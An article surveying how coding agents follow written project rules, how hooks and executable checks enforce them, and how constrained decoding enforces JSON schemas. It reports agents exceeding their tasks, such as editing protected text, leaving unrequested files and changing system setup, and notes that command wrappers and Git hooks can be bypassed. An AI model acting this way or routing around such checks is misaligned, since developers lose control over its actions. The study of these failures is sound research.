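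In the first condition, the agents violated 43.1% of the applicable rules. They tried to open the guidelines in only 28.9% of runs and retrieved any of the text in only 12.6%, so most of their compliance came from default behavior and from imitating existing code. The table gives the results for mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness.

| Model | Runs that obtained the online rules | Compliance | Runs that opened the local file | Compliance |
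|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.2% | 51.8% | 100% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.4% | 53.9% | 100% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.6% | 61.3% | 100% | 67.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.2% | 55.9% | 42.6% | 56.9% |

Gemini is the most useful case because it almost never saw the rules in the first condition and always opened them in the second. It complied with 53.9% of the applicable rules in the first condition and 65.3% in the second. The field study's 59.8% falls between these figures. The rules and checks differ too much for a direct comparison, but an average of that size is clearly possible even when the project file contributes very little.

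The effect of reading the rules depended on their subject. Compliance with coding style rules rose only from 84.0% to 85.1%, since the agents already followed most of them. For commit conventions, it rose from 59.9% to 87.0%. These conventions are hard to guess. Django, for example, requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask prohibits one. Compliance remained lowest for rules on AI-assisted contributions, such as a duty to disclose the use of AI, rising from 15.3% to 26.6%.

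These checks are programs too, and they have faults of their own. Two reviewers accepted 87.2% of a sample of 150.

A rule that no agent would follow by chance removes the problem of defaults. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added such a rule as the last line of the project file in 86 tasks. The rule required the comment "# @tracked" directly below the first line of every Python function that the agent added or changed. They tried four wordings, ran each task three times per wording, and counted a session as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

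| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment ..." | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| "If you add or modify a Python function, ..." | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| "Never add or modify a Python function without ..." | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Without the instruction, all these figures would presumably be zero, so one sentence accounts for almost all of Claude Opus 5's 78.0%. Even with the best wording, the same model left the comment out of at least one function in about a fifth of sessions. For Claude Sonnet 5, rewording the instruction without changing its meaning lowered compliance from 71.6% to 17.3%.

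The two open models nearly always failed, but they ran in a different harness, qwen-code, so the cause may be how that harness passes on the project file. Tsuchida and colleagues' advice to avoid conditional phrasing fits the three models for which wording made a clear difference, but they tested only one sentence per wording, so another "if" sentence might do better.

### What a mask can reach

An agent acts by writing a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. A decoding constraint can control the form of that text by allowing only the names of existing tools, requiring every mandatory argument and restricting an argument to a list of permitted values. Such constraints can enforce some project rules, such as one that requires structured instead of free-form tool parameters.

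Decoding constraints can enforce other rules only if the harness has a suitable tool. The guidelines of SymPy, a mathematics library, limit the first line of a commit message to 71 characters. If the agent commits through a dedicated tool with a field for that line, a mask can end the field before it exceeds the limit. If the agent types a command into a general-purpose shell, the message may be part of a longer string or in a file that the string refers to, so the constrainer would have to interpret shell commands.

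The "# @tracked" rule has a similar weakness. When the agent writes a new function, a mask could force the comment after the first line. But when the agent changes a line in the middle of an existing function, its output may not include the function's first line, so there is nowhere to insert the comment.

A mask cannot by itself enforce a rule that the agent must run the tests before each commit, because it acts only on the text the model is writing, and the rule concerns what has already happened on the computer. Forcing the model to write the test command would not ensure that the tests finish or pass. The harness could withhold the commit tool until the tests pass, and a mask could block any call to the tool until then, but other software would have to check that the tests had passed.

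Dang and colleagues found that when coding agents solved a task successfully, 50.3% of their violations of project rules happened during the work and were not visible in the final result. Their example is an agent committing code without first running the tests.

### Checks outside the model

A program that runs between the model and the computer can enforce such a rule. In Claude Code, developers can attach their own code, called a hook, to fixed points in a session. Anthropic's guide lists uses such as formatting files after an edit and blocking a command before it runs. For the test rule, a hook would recognize the commit command, run the tests and refuse the commit if any failed, so enforcement wouldn't depend on the model following the rule.

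The version-control program Git has its own commit hooks, which work with any agent, although an option of the commit command skips them. The server that stores the shared code can repeat the tests and refuse changes that fail, and an agent without administrator rights can't turn off this check. Voria and colleagues suggest moving workflow rules into tools like these, though they call the evidence tentative.

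*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) automatically turns the rules in a project file into checks. A language model reads the file and writes a small program for each rule that a program can test. To enforce rules about commands, the system puts a wrapper in front of the real program. If the project forbids "npm run compile" and the agent tries it, the wrapper stops the command and returns a message that includes the text of the rule. Other checks search the code for forbidden patterns or trace dependencies between parts of the project.

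Sharma ran 300 bug-fixing tasks with GPT-5.2 using three setups. The agent had the rules in its input in all three. In the second setup, another language model also reviewed the work and gave feedback, and in the third, the feedback came from the checks.

| | Rules in the input only | Review by another model | Executable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results without a violation | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
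| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average time per task | 328 s | 461 s | 422 s |

The checks left no violations of rules about commands or project structure. All the remaining violations were of rules about the code itself. For those rules, the system reported a problem and the agent had up to five rounds to correct it.

The same programs that gave the agent feedback also scored all three versions, which favours the checks because the agent could correct exactly what the score measured. People reviewed 384 violations that the programs had reported in existing code and confirmed 82.8% of them. The share of solved tasks avoids that bias because the projects' own tests determined it. That share rose slightly, so strict rules didn't stop the agent from fixing bugs, although some of the gain may come from the extra rounds of work.

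Turning a prose rule into a program also requires resolving its ambiguities. Sharma's system interprets rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three rival package managers throughout the project, even if the rule's author meant only one folder. Some rules are hard to turn into code. For example, a rule in the project for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, forbids one component from using another's storage keys just to change that other component. A checker can't detect a breach without understanding the code's purpose. Sharma's system uses a language model to check such rules and issues only warnings. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a similar division, but leaves a clear rule as plain guidance if no reliable check exists and sets ambiguous rules aside.

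The command wrappers stop an agent that has forgotten a rule, but an agent looking for a way around the rule can usually start the program by its full path instead of its name. Sharma acknowledges this and says the system is not a security barrier.

### Agents that exceed their task

All these checks require a written rule, but few people would think to tell an agent not to rewrite the description of a function it has to complete, or not to leave test files behind. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do such things by comparing files before and after about 7,400 small tasks, such as completing a function, moving it to another file or running it. The tasks were built from 115 real repositories.

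When GPT-5 had to complete functions in the OpenHands harness, it changed the supplied description or other protected text in 59.33% of cases. In tasks that only asked the agent to run or test a function, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 left unrequested files behind in 79% of cases. Some of these files may be harmless, since the testing tasks allowed a separate test script where needed. In the same run-or-test tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash in OpenHands made unnecessary changes to the computer's setup, such as installing packages, in 53% of cases. It did so in 11% of cases in another harness, smolagents, so this behavior depends on the tools around the model as well as the model.

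Comparing files can show whether an agent created a file, but deciding whether a change to the setup was necessary takes judgement, and Do and colleagues used a language model for this. In a sample, the model agreed with human reviewers 92.5% of the time on this question, but only 72.0% of the time on whether the agent had achieved the task. The tested models all date from 2025, so the rates may be lower for current models.

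The researchers then tried to reduce the problem in two harnesses with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They first added written rules to the prompt, such as an instruction to inspect the relevant files before acting. Next, they left the prompt as it was and added five narrow tools, including one that can change only a single function. Finally, a second model chose the rules and tools that suited each task. The table shows the average over 11 types of misbehaviour, including failure to complete the task.

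| | smolagents | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 12.77% | 18.19% |
| Written rules | 13.02% | 17.04% |
| Narrow tools | 10.54% | 15.79% |
| Rules and tools chosen for each task | 6.11% | 12.31% |

Written rules made almost no difference to the average. In smolagents, they reduced failures to read the right files from 52.17% to 39.33%, but the share of tasks the agent failed to complete rose from 32.11% to 44.00%. The last version cut misbehaviour by 52% and 32%. Do and colleagues conclude that agents need better tools more than better prompts, and the third row supports this. How much of the further improvement came from the tools is less clear, because they tested no version that gave the agent task-specific rules without the tools.

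A narrow tool works somewhat like a mask on actions, because an agent that edits through it can't change the rest of the file. But the agents in OpenHands still had the general file editor and the shell, and sometimes used them to make changes that the narrow tools would have prevented. Do and colleagues also tested Progent, a system that blocks forbidden actions while the agent works. Progent reduced unnecessary changes to the setup from 26.17% to 12.22% of cases in OpenHands, compared with 16.39% for their own method. They caution that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Progent imposes hard limits during the run, whereas their method leaves the agent free to use the other tools.

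## JSON output, from a request in the prompt to an enforced schema

Coding agents usually write their tool calls in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. Many other systems that pass a model's output to software use it too, for example to read invoices or fill in medical records. A JSON object is a set of named fields between curly brackets. A company might ask a model to turn each of its invoices into an object like this:

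`{"supplier": "Acme", "total": 120, "paid": false}`

The schema for these objects would require the supplier to be a string (text in quotation marks), the total to be an integer, and "paid" to be true or false. It would also require all three fields and forbid any others.

Even if a developer pastes the schema into the prompt and adds "Return only JSON", the model may begin with "Here is the data you asked for:" or put the object between code fences. It may also leave out "paid", invent a field called "currency", or put the total in quotation marks, which makes it a string. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists invalid syntax, missing fields and inconsistent types among the problems that can remain even with careful prompting. Most of these errors would hardly bother a person reading the reply, but a program that expects the exact format will fail.

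### From schema to mask

To enforce the schema during decoding, the constrainer first translates it into a grammar. Leaving out optional spaces, the main rule for the invoice is:

`record = { "supplier" : STRING , "total" : INTEGER , "paid" : BOOLEAN }`

Further rules define the words in capitals. A BOOLEAN, for example, is either true or false. This grammar fixes the order of the fields, although JSON itself does not.

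The constrainer then converts the grammar into a machine that tracks the current position in the record. Each position, or state, determines what may come next.

| Text so far | Allowed next |
|---|---|
| nothing | `{` |
| `{` | `"supplier"` |
| `{"supplier": "Acme` | more text, or the closing quotation mark |
| `... "total": ` | a digit or a minus sign |
| `... "total": 120` | another digit, or a comma |
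| `... "paid": ` | `true` or `false` |
| `... "paid": false` | `}` |
| `... "paid": false}` | the stop token |

Masking everything else at each state rules out all the failures above. A preamble or code fence can't appear because the first character must be an opening bracket. The closing bracket is allowed only after "paid" has a value, so the model can't skip that field. No state allows the name "currency".

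The invoice needs only a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states. That is not enough when an object can contain others of its own kind to any depth, such as a comment whose replies have their own replies. The constrainer then has to track which brackets are open and in what order, so it uses a parser with a stack, a list of everything opened but not yet closed. *The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo, 2025) traces both kinds of machine to early work on constrained decoding. Outlines, a widely used constrainer, turns each schema into regular expressions, patterns that a finite-state machine can check.

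### Tokens that straddle grammar symbols

The table above shows characters and field names, but the model generates tokens, whose boundaries often don't match those of the grammar's symbols. A token can be part of a symbol, such as "Ac" in "Acme", or it can span several, such as a closing quotation mark, a comma, a space and the opening quotation mark of the next field name. This second token is allowed after "Acme" because another field follows. If the supplier were the last field, the token would be forbidden, even though its first character would be allowed.

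Whether a token is allowed sometimes depends on text much further back. For example, a token made of two closing brackets is allowed only if at least two brackets are open, so the constrainer has to check the stack.

The constrainer therefore checks a token in two steps. A lexer groups the characters into grammar symbols, such as strings and commas, and the parser then tests whether those symbols can come next. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, point out that a simple constrainer would do this for every token in the vocabulary at every step. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3's has about 262,000.

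Current constrainers avoid most of this work. Some organize the vocabulary by opening characters, so that rejecting "x" where a number is required also rejects every longer token that starts with "x". Many work out in advance which grammar symbols each token produces. Inside a string, thousands of ordinary words just continue the string, so one parser test covers them all. Others sort the tokens for each parser state in advance into those that are always allowed, never allowed, or dependent on the rest of the stack. Only the last group needs checking during generation.

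Li and colleagues eliminate that last group too. Their software works out in advance which stacks would accept each token and combines these conditions into a single classifier. During generation, the constrainer reads the stack once and looks up a finished mask. With Llama 3's vocabulary and JSON schemas, this took an average of 2.3 microseconds per token, compared with 73 for LLGuidance, the fastest existing constrainer in the test, and about 26,000 for XGrammar. But the preparation took 28 seconds per schema, so the method saves time only for schemas that a developer uses often.

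LLGuidance is already fast enough for most uses of JSON. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) measured about 15,000 microseconds per token for an unconstrained 8-billion-parameter model, so another 73 microseconds would add about half a percent. The difference matters more for very small models and for servers that handle many requests at once, where the model's own computation takes less time per token.

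Enforcement can even make generation faster. After the opening bracket in the invoice example, the text has to continue with "supplier", a colon and a quotation mark, so the software can insert these characters without running the model, as the constrainer Guidance does. In tests by Geng and colleagues on schemas for function calls, Guidance took a median of 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 without a constraint. Outlines and the constrainer built into llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, each took about 30. Outlines also took about 3.5 seconds to compile each schema before generation could start. These measurements date from early 2025 and cover one request at a time.

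### Compliance with and without enforcement

Nguyen and colleagues measured how often replies could be read as JSON before and after enforcement. They asked ten open models to join the last letters of eight names and return an object with two fields, "reason" for the steps and "answer" for the result. The table shows the results for seven of the models.

| Replies that a strict parser could read | Schema in the prompt only | Schema enforced |
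|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma2-9B | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.7% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.4% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.4% | 93.8% |

A model that scored zero may still have been able to write JSON. Nguyen and colleagues describe two common kinds of failure. In one, the model explained its steps in prose and then gave a correct JSON object. In the other, it wrote only the object but wrapped it in a code fence. Many programs would accept the fenced version, but the parser in this test did not. Nguyen and colleagues defend the strict parser on the grounds that the enforced schema would not allow a fence either. They don't report what share of the failures a more tolerant parser would have recovered.

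With the same format instruction on school maths problems, Llama3-8B's rate of readable JSON rose from 0% to 58.7%, while Qwen3-8B's fell from 100% to 62.6%. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's compliance rate on one task will hold for another.

With enforcement, Qwen3.5-27B produced valid JSON only 93.8% of the time, although enforcement should make every reply valid. The paper doesn't explain the remaining failures, but the 600-token limit on replies is the likely cause. The "reason" field allows text of any length, so a long explanation could use up the limit before the object was complete. The results for Qwen3.5-4B fit this explanation, since enforcement corrected almost none of its failures. All ten models reached at least 99.6% in another version of the test, where they reasoned in ordinary prose and the constraint applied only to a short JSON answer at the end.

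*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found a similar pattern with six open models and four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Enforcement raised the overall share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not make the answers more accurate. For JSON alone, the share rose from 65.0% to 96.2%, while LaTeX reached only 81.4%. The smallest model, SmolLM3-3B, went from 36.1% to 86.1% across the four formats.

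Lee and colleagues state that enforcement guarantees valid output, but 7.8% of their enforced outputs were invalid, and they don't say why. An ordinary answer would fit well within their limit of 8,192 tokens, but a model that repeats itself could still reach it, because the grammar lets a string continue indefinitely. Ted Sanders of OpenAI describes this kind of failure in a comment that Willison reproduces in *OpenAI structured outputs*. He says enforcement makes failures rarer but worse, since a confused model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid text.

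Describing the format in the prompt remains useful when a grammar enforces it. When Lee and colleagues enforced a grammar without mentioning the format in the prompt, the output was incoherent, so they left that combination out of their study. A mask can force the model to open a "reason" field, but it doesn't indicate what the field is for.

Newer commercial models often produce valid JSON from an instruction alone. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a schema in the prompt and asked them to extract information from short texts. GPT-5.4 met the schema in 99.97% of cases, and the median model did so in 97.5%. On meeting transcripts, which are much longer, GPT-5.4's rate fell to 86.9%.

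The researchers then had the providers enforce the schema on answers for the 115 meeting transcripts. The share of valid outputs rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77.3% to 86.9% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. The paper gives no reason for the fall of about seven transcripts. All models had a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, so truncated objects may account for many of the failures here too.

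### What providers guarantee

OpenAI introduced schema enforcement in August 2024. Its *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that, with enforcement, a new version of GPT-4o scored 100% on the company's own test of complex schemas, while an older GPT-4 model without it scored less than 40%. This comparison overstates the effect of enforcement, because OpenAI had also trained the newer model to understand complicated schemas. Anthropic followed with a public beta in November 2025. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), the feature became generally available in February 2026.

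Both companies now present enforcement as a guarantee. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* tells developers that they no longer need to check the format of a response or request it again. Anthropic makes a similar promise, based on constrained decoding, and offers the same kind of enforcement for tool call arguments.

The guarantee has exceptions. A model may refuse a request on safety grounds instead of returning a record, and OpenAI says that software can detect these refusals. An output can also end too early. AWS warns that on Bedrock, its service offering models from several companies, a response that reaches the token limit is incomplete JSON even when enforcement is on. Bedrock reports the limit as the reason for stopping, and a program should check this before reading the object.

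Providers also support only part of the schema language. According to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*, enforcement for Claude does not cover limits on numbers or string length, so it would not cover a rule that the invoice total be at least 1. Every object in the schema must also forbid additional fields. According to Databricks' *Structured outputs*, its service allows at most 64 field names per schema and does not enforce limits on length or size, and deeply nested schemas lower the quality of the output.

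Sanders gave speed as the reason for OpenAI's restrictions at launch. He also said the first request with a new schema would be slow, because the company had to turn the schema into a grammar before using it. A developer who uses each schema only once would have that delay on every request.

### Which schemas a constrainer can handle

When a schema contains a rule that the constrainer doesn't support, the constrainer can reject the schema or ignore the rule. Rejection is inconvenient, but the developer notices it. If the constrainer ignores the rule, the output may break that rule without any warning.

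Geng and colleagues studied this in early 2025 using 9,558 schemas, most of them from real software projects. They distinguish three kinds of coverage. Declared coverage means that the constrainer accepts the schema without an error. Empirical coverage means that the output it produces in the test is also valid. True coverage means that it allows every output the schema permits and no others. Testing can't establish true coverage, because most schemas permit an unlimited number of outputs.

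The compliance rate is the share of accepted schemas for which the output was valid, calculated by dividing empirical coverage by declared coverage. The table shows the results for medium-sized GitHub schemas, which have 30 to 100 fields.

| | Declared coverage | Empirical coverage | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% | 38% | 38% |
| Guidance | 79% | 69% | 87% |
| llama.cpp | 77% | 57% | 74% |
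| XGrammar | 79% | 52% | 66% |
| Outlines | 72% | 29% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 13% | 12% | 92% |

OpenAI's service rejected most of these schemas but rarely failed on those it accepted. Geng and colleagues interpret this as a choice to support only what the company could enforce reliably. The rows are not fully comparable, because OpenAI's comes from its own model and the others come from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Outlines failed on many schemas because it exceeded the time limits of 40 seconds for compiling and another 40 for generating. It needed up to ten minutes to process some common features, such as a minimum number of items in a list.

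Empirical coverage also counts valid output that the model would have produced without a constrainer. On the schemas for function calls, Llama produced valid output 90% of the time without a constraint, and the four open-source constrainers raised this only to between 93% and 96%. The difference was larger on the GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields, where the unconstrained model reached 13% and Guidance, the best of the four, reached 41%.

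Geng and colleagues also used the official JSON Schema test suite, which contains valid and invalid objects for 45 groups of features, to find errors that a capable model might mask. A constrainer is too strict if it blocks a valid object and too lenient if it lets an invalid one through. XGrammar rejected schemas in only three groups but let invalid objects through in 38. Outlines rejected schemas in 42 groups and let invalid objects through in eight. Guidance rejected schemas in 25 groups and let invalid objects through in only one.

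Guidance did best overall, but the researchers published the benchmark through the Guidance project, so they may have known its strengths and weaknesses better than its rivals'. The constrainers have also changed since early 2025. In August 2026, Li and colleagues reported that XGrammar and LLGuidance (the newer software behind Guidance) correctly accepted or rejected at least 99.9% of their JSON samples. Those samples differ from the earlier study's, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't directly measure progress.

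Some schema features are still unsupported. In another test by Li and colleagues, the script they used to turn schemas into grammars failed on 11 of 100 schemas. They rewrote six of these in an equivalent form. For the other five, they enforced only the general grammar of JSON, which ensures matching brackets and quotation marks but not the right fields.

### Valid JSON with wrong values

Enforcing a schema would not stop the model from naming the wrong supplier on the invoice. Singh and colleagues measured how often such errors occur by comparing every value in a model's output with a reference answer that people had written and checked. In the main test, which used short passages from Wikipedia, 99.97% of GPT-5.4's outputs met the schema, but only 82.5% of the values were right, and 48.6% of the objects had no errors. The best of the 21 models, GLM-4.7, got 83.0% of the values right.

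Some errors are hard to spot. In one example, the source described a person as a "country music artist", but the model wrote "American country music artist". In another, a product's target market was people aged 15 to 35, but the model wrote "25 to 35". Both outputs have the right fields and types, so a program would store them without reporting an error.

The scoring is strict, so the models may have done better than these figures suggest. The value "United States" counted as wrong if the reference said "American", and a list in a different order could lose points for every item. When Singh and colleagues gave partial credit for matching words, GPT-5.4's score rose from 82.5% to 88.7%. They also estimate that about 3% of the reference answers for these texts contained errors before they corrected the ones they found. The company behind the study sells one of the ranked models, though that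 model didn't come first.

The meeting transcripts were far harder. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got only 23.7% of the values right. Enforcing the schema raised its score to 27.0%, while GPT-5.4's fell from 18.0% to 17.3%. Most of the errors were therefore in the extracted values, which a rule about format couldn't correct.

Enforcement helps more when a small model gets the content right but the field names or types wrong. Li and colleagues asked models to turn short descriptions into JSON objects and counted only exact matches with the reference. Gemma 3 270M got 28.3% right without a constraint, 29.3% with the general JSON grammar and 56.6% with the specific schema. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, the schema raised the score only from 64.7% to 67.7%.

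A stricter schema can exclude some wrong values. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tasks, the correct answer always had four letters, which a schema could require. One model worked out the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya". Under a schema that required four letters, it answered "oyaa". But if the model had worked out four wrong letters, the schema would have accepted those too.

A mask can also introduce an error. Geng and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that is about to write "89,000" where the schema requires a plain number. The mask blocks the comma, and the model, now in an unfamiliar sequence, might add one zero too many and write 890000. In the invoice example, the mask would allow the comma, because a comma after the total leads to the next field. Once the model wrote "89,", the constrainer would require "paid", and the company would record a total of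 89 instead of 89,000.

### Checking and trying again

Long before providers offered enforcement, developers wrote programs that check the finished reply against the schema and send the request again if the reply is invalid. This method works with any model and needs no access to the token probabilities. It can also apply rules that a provider's enforcement leaves out, such as a minimum for the total, and rules that a schema can't express, such as that the total must equal the sum of the items on the invoice.

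If 95% of replies are valid and attempts are independent, the chance that three in a row fail is 0.05³, or one in 8,000, and the average request takes about 1.05 attempts. Retrying is much less attractive for a model that often fails. At the 65.0% rate that Lee and colleagues measured for JSON without enforcement, all three attempts would fail for about one request in 23, and the average request would take almost one and a half attempts.

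Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. At a temperature of zero, the model will usually repeat the same reply to the same prompt, mistakes included. Nguyen and colleagues used this setting, so sending the prompt again would hardly have helped Llama3-8B, which never produced readable JSON in the letter task. If code fences caused some of its failures, removing them before reading the reply would fix those with less computation than a retry.

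Failures also tend to concentrate on certain inputs, even when the software samples at random. A very long invoice may exceed the token limit on every attempt. If the 5% of failures all came from such invoices, all three attempts would fail for one request in 20, as often as a single attempt would. More realistically, suppose nine out of ten invoices have a 1% risk of an invalid reply and the tenth has a 41% risk. The average is still 5%, but all three attempts would fail for about one invoice in 145.

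Li and colleagues' results show how strong this effect can be, although the study measured correct objects rather than valid ones. Sampling without a constraint, Llama 3.2 1B produced at least one correct object in three attempts for 53.9% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, fifty attempts would have solved practically all of them, but they solved only 80.8%.

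A retry is more likely to succeed if the program changes the request. It can raise the token limit after a truncated reply, or add the checker's error message to the prompt, as executable checks for coding agents do when they return the text of a broken rule. Neither change helps if a valid record names the wrong supplier, because the record passes the schema check and the program doesn't retry.

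## How banning one PyTorch function led to the wrong replacement

A mask can make a model give a wrong answer even when the model's second choice was right. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a function from the machine-learning library PyTorch that finds the rank of a matrix, which is the number of its linearly independent rows.

PyTorch used to offer this function as torch.matrix_rank, but in versions after 1.8 it is torch.linalg.matrix_rank. In the example, a code comment gives the version as 2.0, and the model has to continue after "return torch.". The constrainer allows only functions that exist in that version.

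| Function | No constraint | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| matrix_rank (no longer exists) | 57.44% | 0% |
| linalg.matrix_rank (right) | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| matrix_power (wrong) | 0.20% | 57.70% |

The model gives "matrix" a probability of 60.46% as the first token, and the constrainer allows it because matrix_power and matrix_exp begin the same way. After "matrix_", the model gives "rank" a probability of 99.59%, but the constrainer blocks it. Most of that probability goes to "power", the most likely of the few tokens left. By then the first token is fixed, so the output can't switch to "linalg".

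The output obeys the constraint because matrix_power exists, but matrix_power multiplies a matrix by itself. Greedy decoding would produce this mistake on every run, because "matrix" is the most probable first token. If the software had instead let the model write freely, discarded every answer that used a missing function and tried again, linalg.matrix_rank would have made up at least 45% of the accepted answers and matrix_power only about 0.5%.

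### A first token that rarely ends well

An invented example with two possible first tokens isolates the cause. The model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, and the rule allows both. The model would reach a valid ending with a probability of 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B.

| Output | No constraint | Mask | Invalid outputs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with a valid ending | 0.009 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
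| B with a valid ending | 0.090 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Invalid | 0.901 | 0 | 0 |

The mask does nothing at the first step, because a valid ending exists after either token. The software therefore picks A 90% of the time, and the mask then forces an ending to which the model gave very low probability. Discarding invalid outputs instead yields B 91% of the time, but takes about ten attempts on average to get a valid one.

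Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, worked out what the software would have to do to get the last column without the wasted attempts. It would choose each token v in proportion to

p(v) × c(v),

where p(v) is the model's probability for the token and c(v) is the chance that the model, writing freely from there, would finish with a valid output. For A this gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and for B it gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A mask in effect sets c(v) to 1 if any valid ending exists, however improbable, and to 0 otherwise. If c(v) happens to be the same for all allowed tokens, it cancels out and the mask does no damage. The exact value is out of reach for real outputs, because it requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations.

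The distortion can also make a model follow a written instruction less often. Mixtral-8x7B complied about 90% of the time when asked for a binary string that ends with a 1. Park and colleagues then enforced a grammar that permits only 00000 and the sixteen five-digit strings that start with a 1. Under this grammar, only 30% of the outputs ended with a 1. The first digit was about equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after a 0 the grammar allowed only 00000.

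### Why a mask never lowers the probability of an allowed answer

Nguyen and colleagues proved a result that seems to contradict all this: a mask can't make an allowed answer less probable. Without a constraint, the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. The mask divides each of these by Z, the total probability of the tokens allowed at that step. Z is never more than 1, so the division can't make the product smaller:

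masked probability = free probability / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ free probability,

where T is the number of tokens in the answer.

The toy case agrees with the proof. Along B's path, Z is 1 at the first step and 0.9 at the second, so B's probability rises from 0.09 to 0.10. Along A's path, Z is 1 and then 0.01, so A's probability rises from 0.009 to 0.90. Neither answer becomes less probable, but A's probability increases a hundredfold while B's barely changes. Discarding invalid outputs divides both original probabilities by 0.099, so B remains ten times as probable as A, whereas the mask makes A nine times as probable as B. Similarly, in the PyTorch example, the right function gained about one percentage point while the wrong one became almost 290 times as probable.

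The proof shows that a mask does at least as well as a single unconstrained attempt, if invalid output counts as failure. It doesn't cover repeated unconstrained attempts, which can do far better than the mask.

The proof also assumes that the prompt, and any reasoning the model has written before the answer, are the same with and without the mask. At every step, at least one allowed token must have a probability above zero. Most importantly, the rule must allow the correct answer, and a constrainer that rejects some correct programs may not. Even when these assumptions hold, the mask makes the correct answer more likely only if it removes a token the model might otherwise have chosen at some step on the way to that answer.

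In the binary-string example, the written instruction accepted strings of any length, but the grammar accepted only certain five-digit strings, so it excluded most of the answers that satisfied the instruction. If every string outside the grammar had counted as a failure, including five-digit ones such as 00001, the unmasked model could not have scored higher than the masked one.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a constraint that also covers the reasoning can make the answer better or worse. The rule may exclude some lines of reasoning that lead to the right answer and keep others that lead to a wrong one, and a developer usually can't tell in advance which of these will matter more.

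### Going back to an earlier token

AdapTrack imitates a programmer who finds that matrix_rank no longer exists, deletes "matrix_" and types something else. Whenever the mask blocks a token, AdapTrack recalculates the probabilities of the tokens it has already chosen. Without matrix_rank, the probability of "matrix" falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. AdapTrack keeps "matrix" with a probability of 0.55 / 60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise goes back and draws a different first token. If the mask blocks only something improbable, the probabilities barely change and generation usually continues. In the toy case, AdapTrack returns B about 91% of the time, which is the correct rate.

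For longer outputs, the results only partly match the model's own probabilities. The software assumes that every beginning it has not yet explored will lead to a valid output, so the proof of correctness covers only the outputs it has explored.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 419 functions of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. Version 2 of TensorFlow keeps these functions from version 1 but puts "compat.v1" in front of their names. The prompt gave the old name but not the version, so only the constrainer included the requirement to use the longer name. The table shows how often each model wrote exactly the right name with greedy decoding.

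| Model | No constraint | Mask | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 7.16% | 18.38% | 54.89% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 5.97% | 10.98% | 50.60% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 1.67% | 10.26% | 45.35% |
| CodeLlama Python 7B | 11.93% | 21.24% | 60.86% |

The mask beat free generation for every model but recovered only a small part of what the models could do. With the mask, Qwen got at least one of ten sampled answers right 50.34% of the time, and a single answer from AdapTrack was right more often than that.

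These tasks were designed to provoke the problem, since a model is likely to start writing the old name, which can't lead to a correct answer. The gap was smaller on 1,000 real files from GitHub, each cut off where the programmer first used one of these functions. The four models got 16% to 22% right without a constraint, 30% to 36% with the mask and 41% to 49% with AdapTrack. On general programming exercises with type rules enforced, AdapTrack beat the mask by only 0.6 to 5 percentage points. How much a mask distorts the output therefore depends heavily on the task.

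Going back takes extra computation. On the TensorFlow functions, AdapTrack ran the model 47% to 58% more often than the mask did when only the longer names were valid, and 16% to 20% more often when the old names were valid. Li and colleagues count runs of the model rather than time. Limiting how far AdapTrack could go back to eight tokens preserved nearly all of the gain.

### Learning which beginnings fail

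ASAp, the fix proposed by Park and colleagues, updates its estimates between outputs instead of going back within one. It generates the first output with ordinary masking, then records how much probability the mask removed and lowers its estimate of c(v) for the tokens that led there. If the first output in the toy case starts with A, ASAp then has the correct value of 0.01 for A but still assumes 1 for B. The next output therefore has a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 92%, of starting with B.

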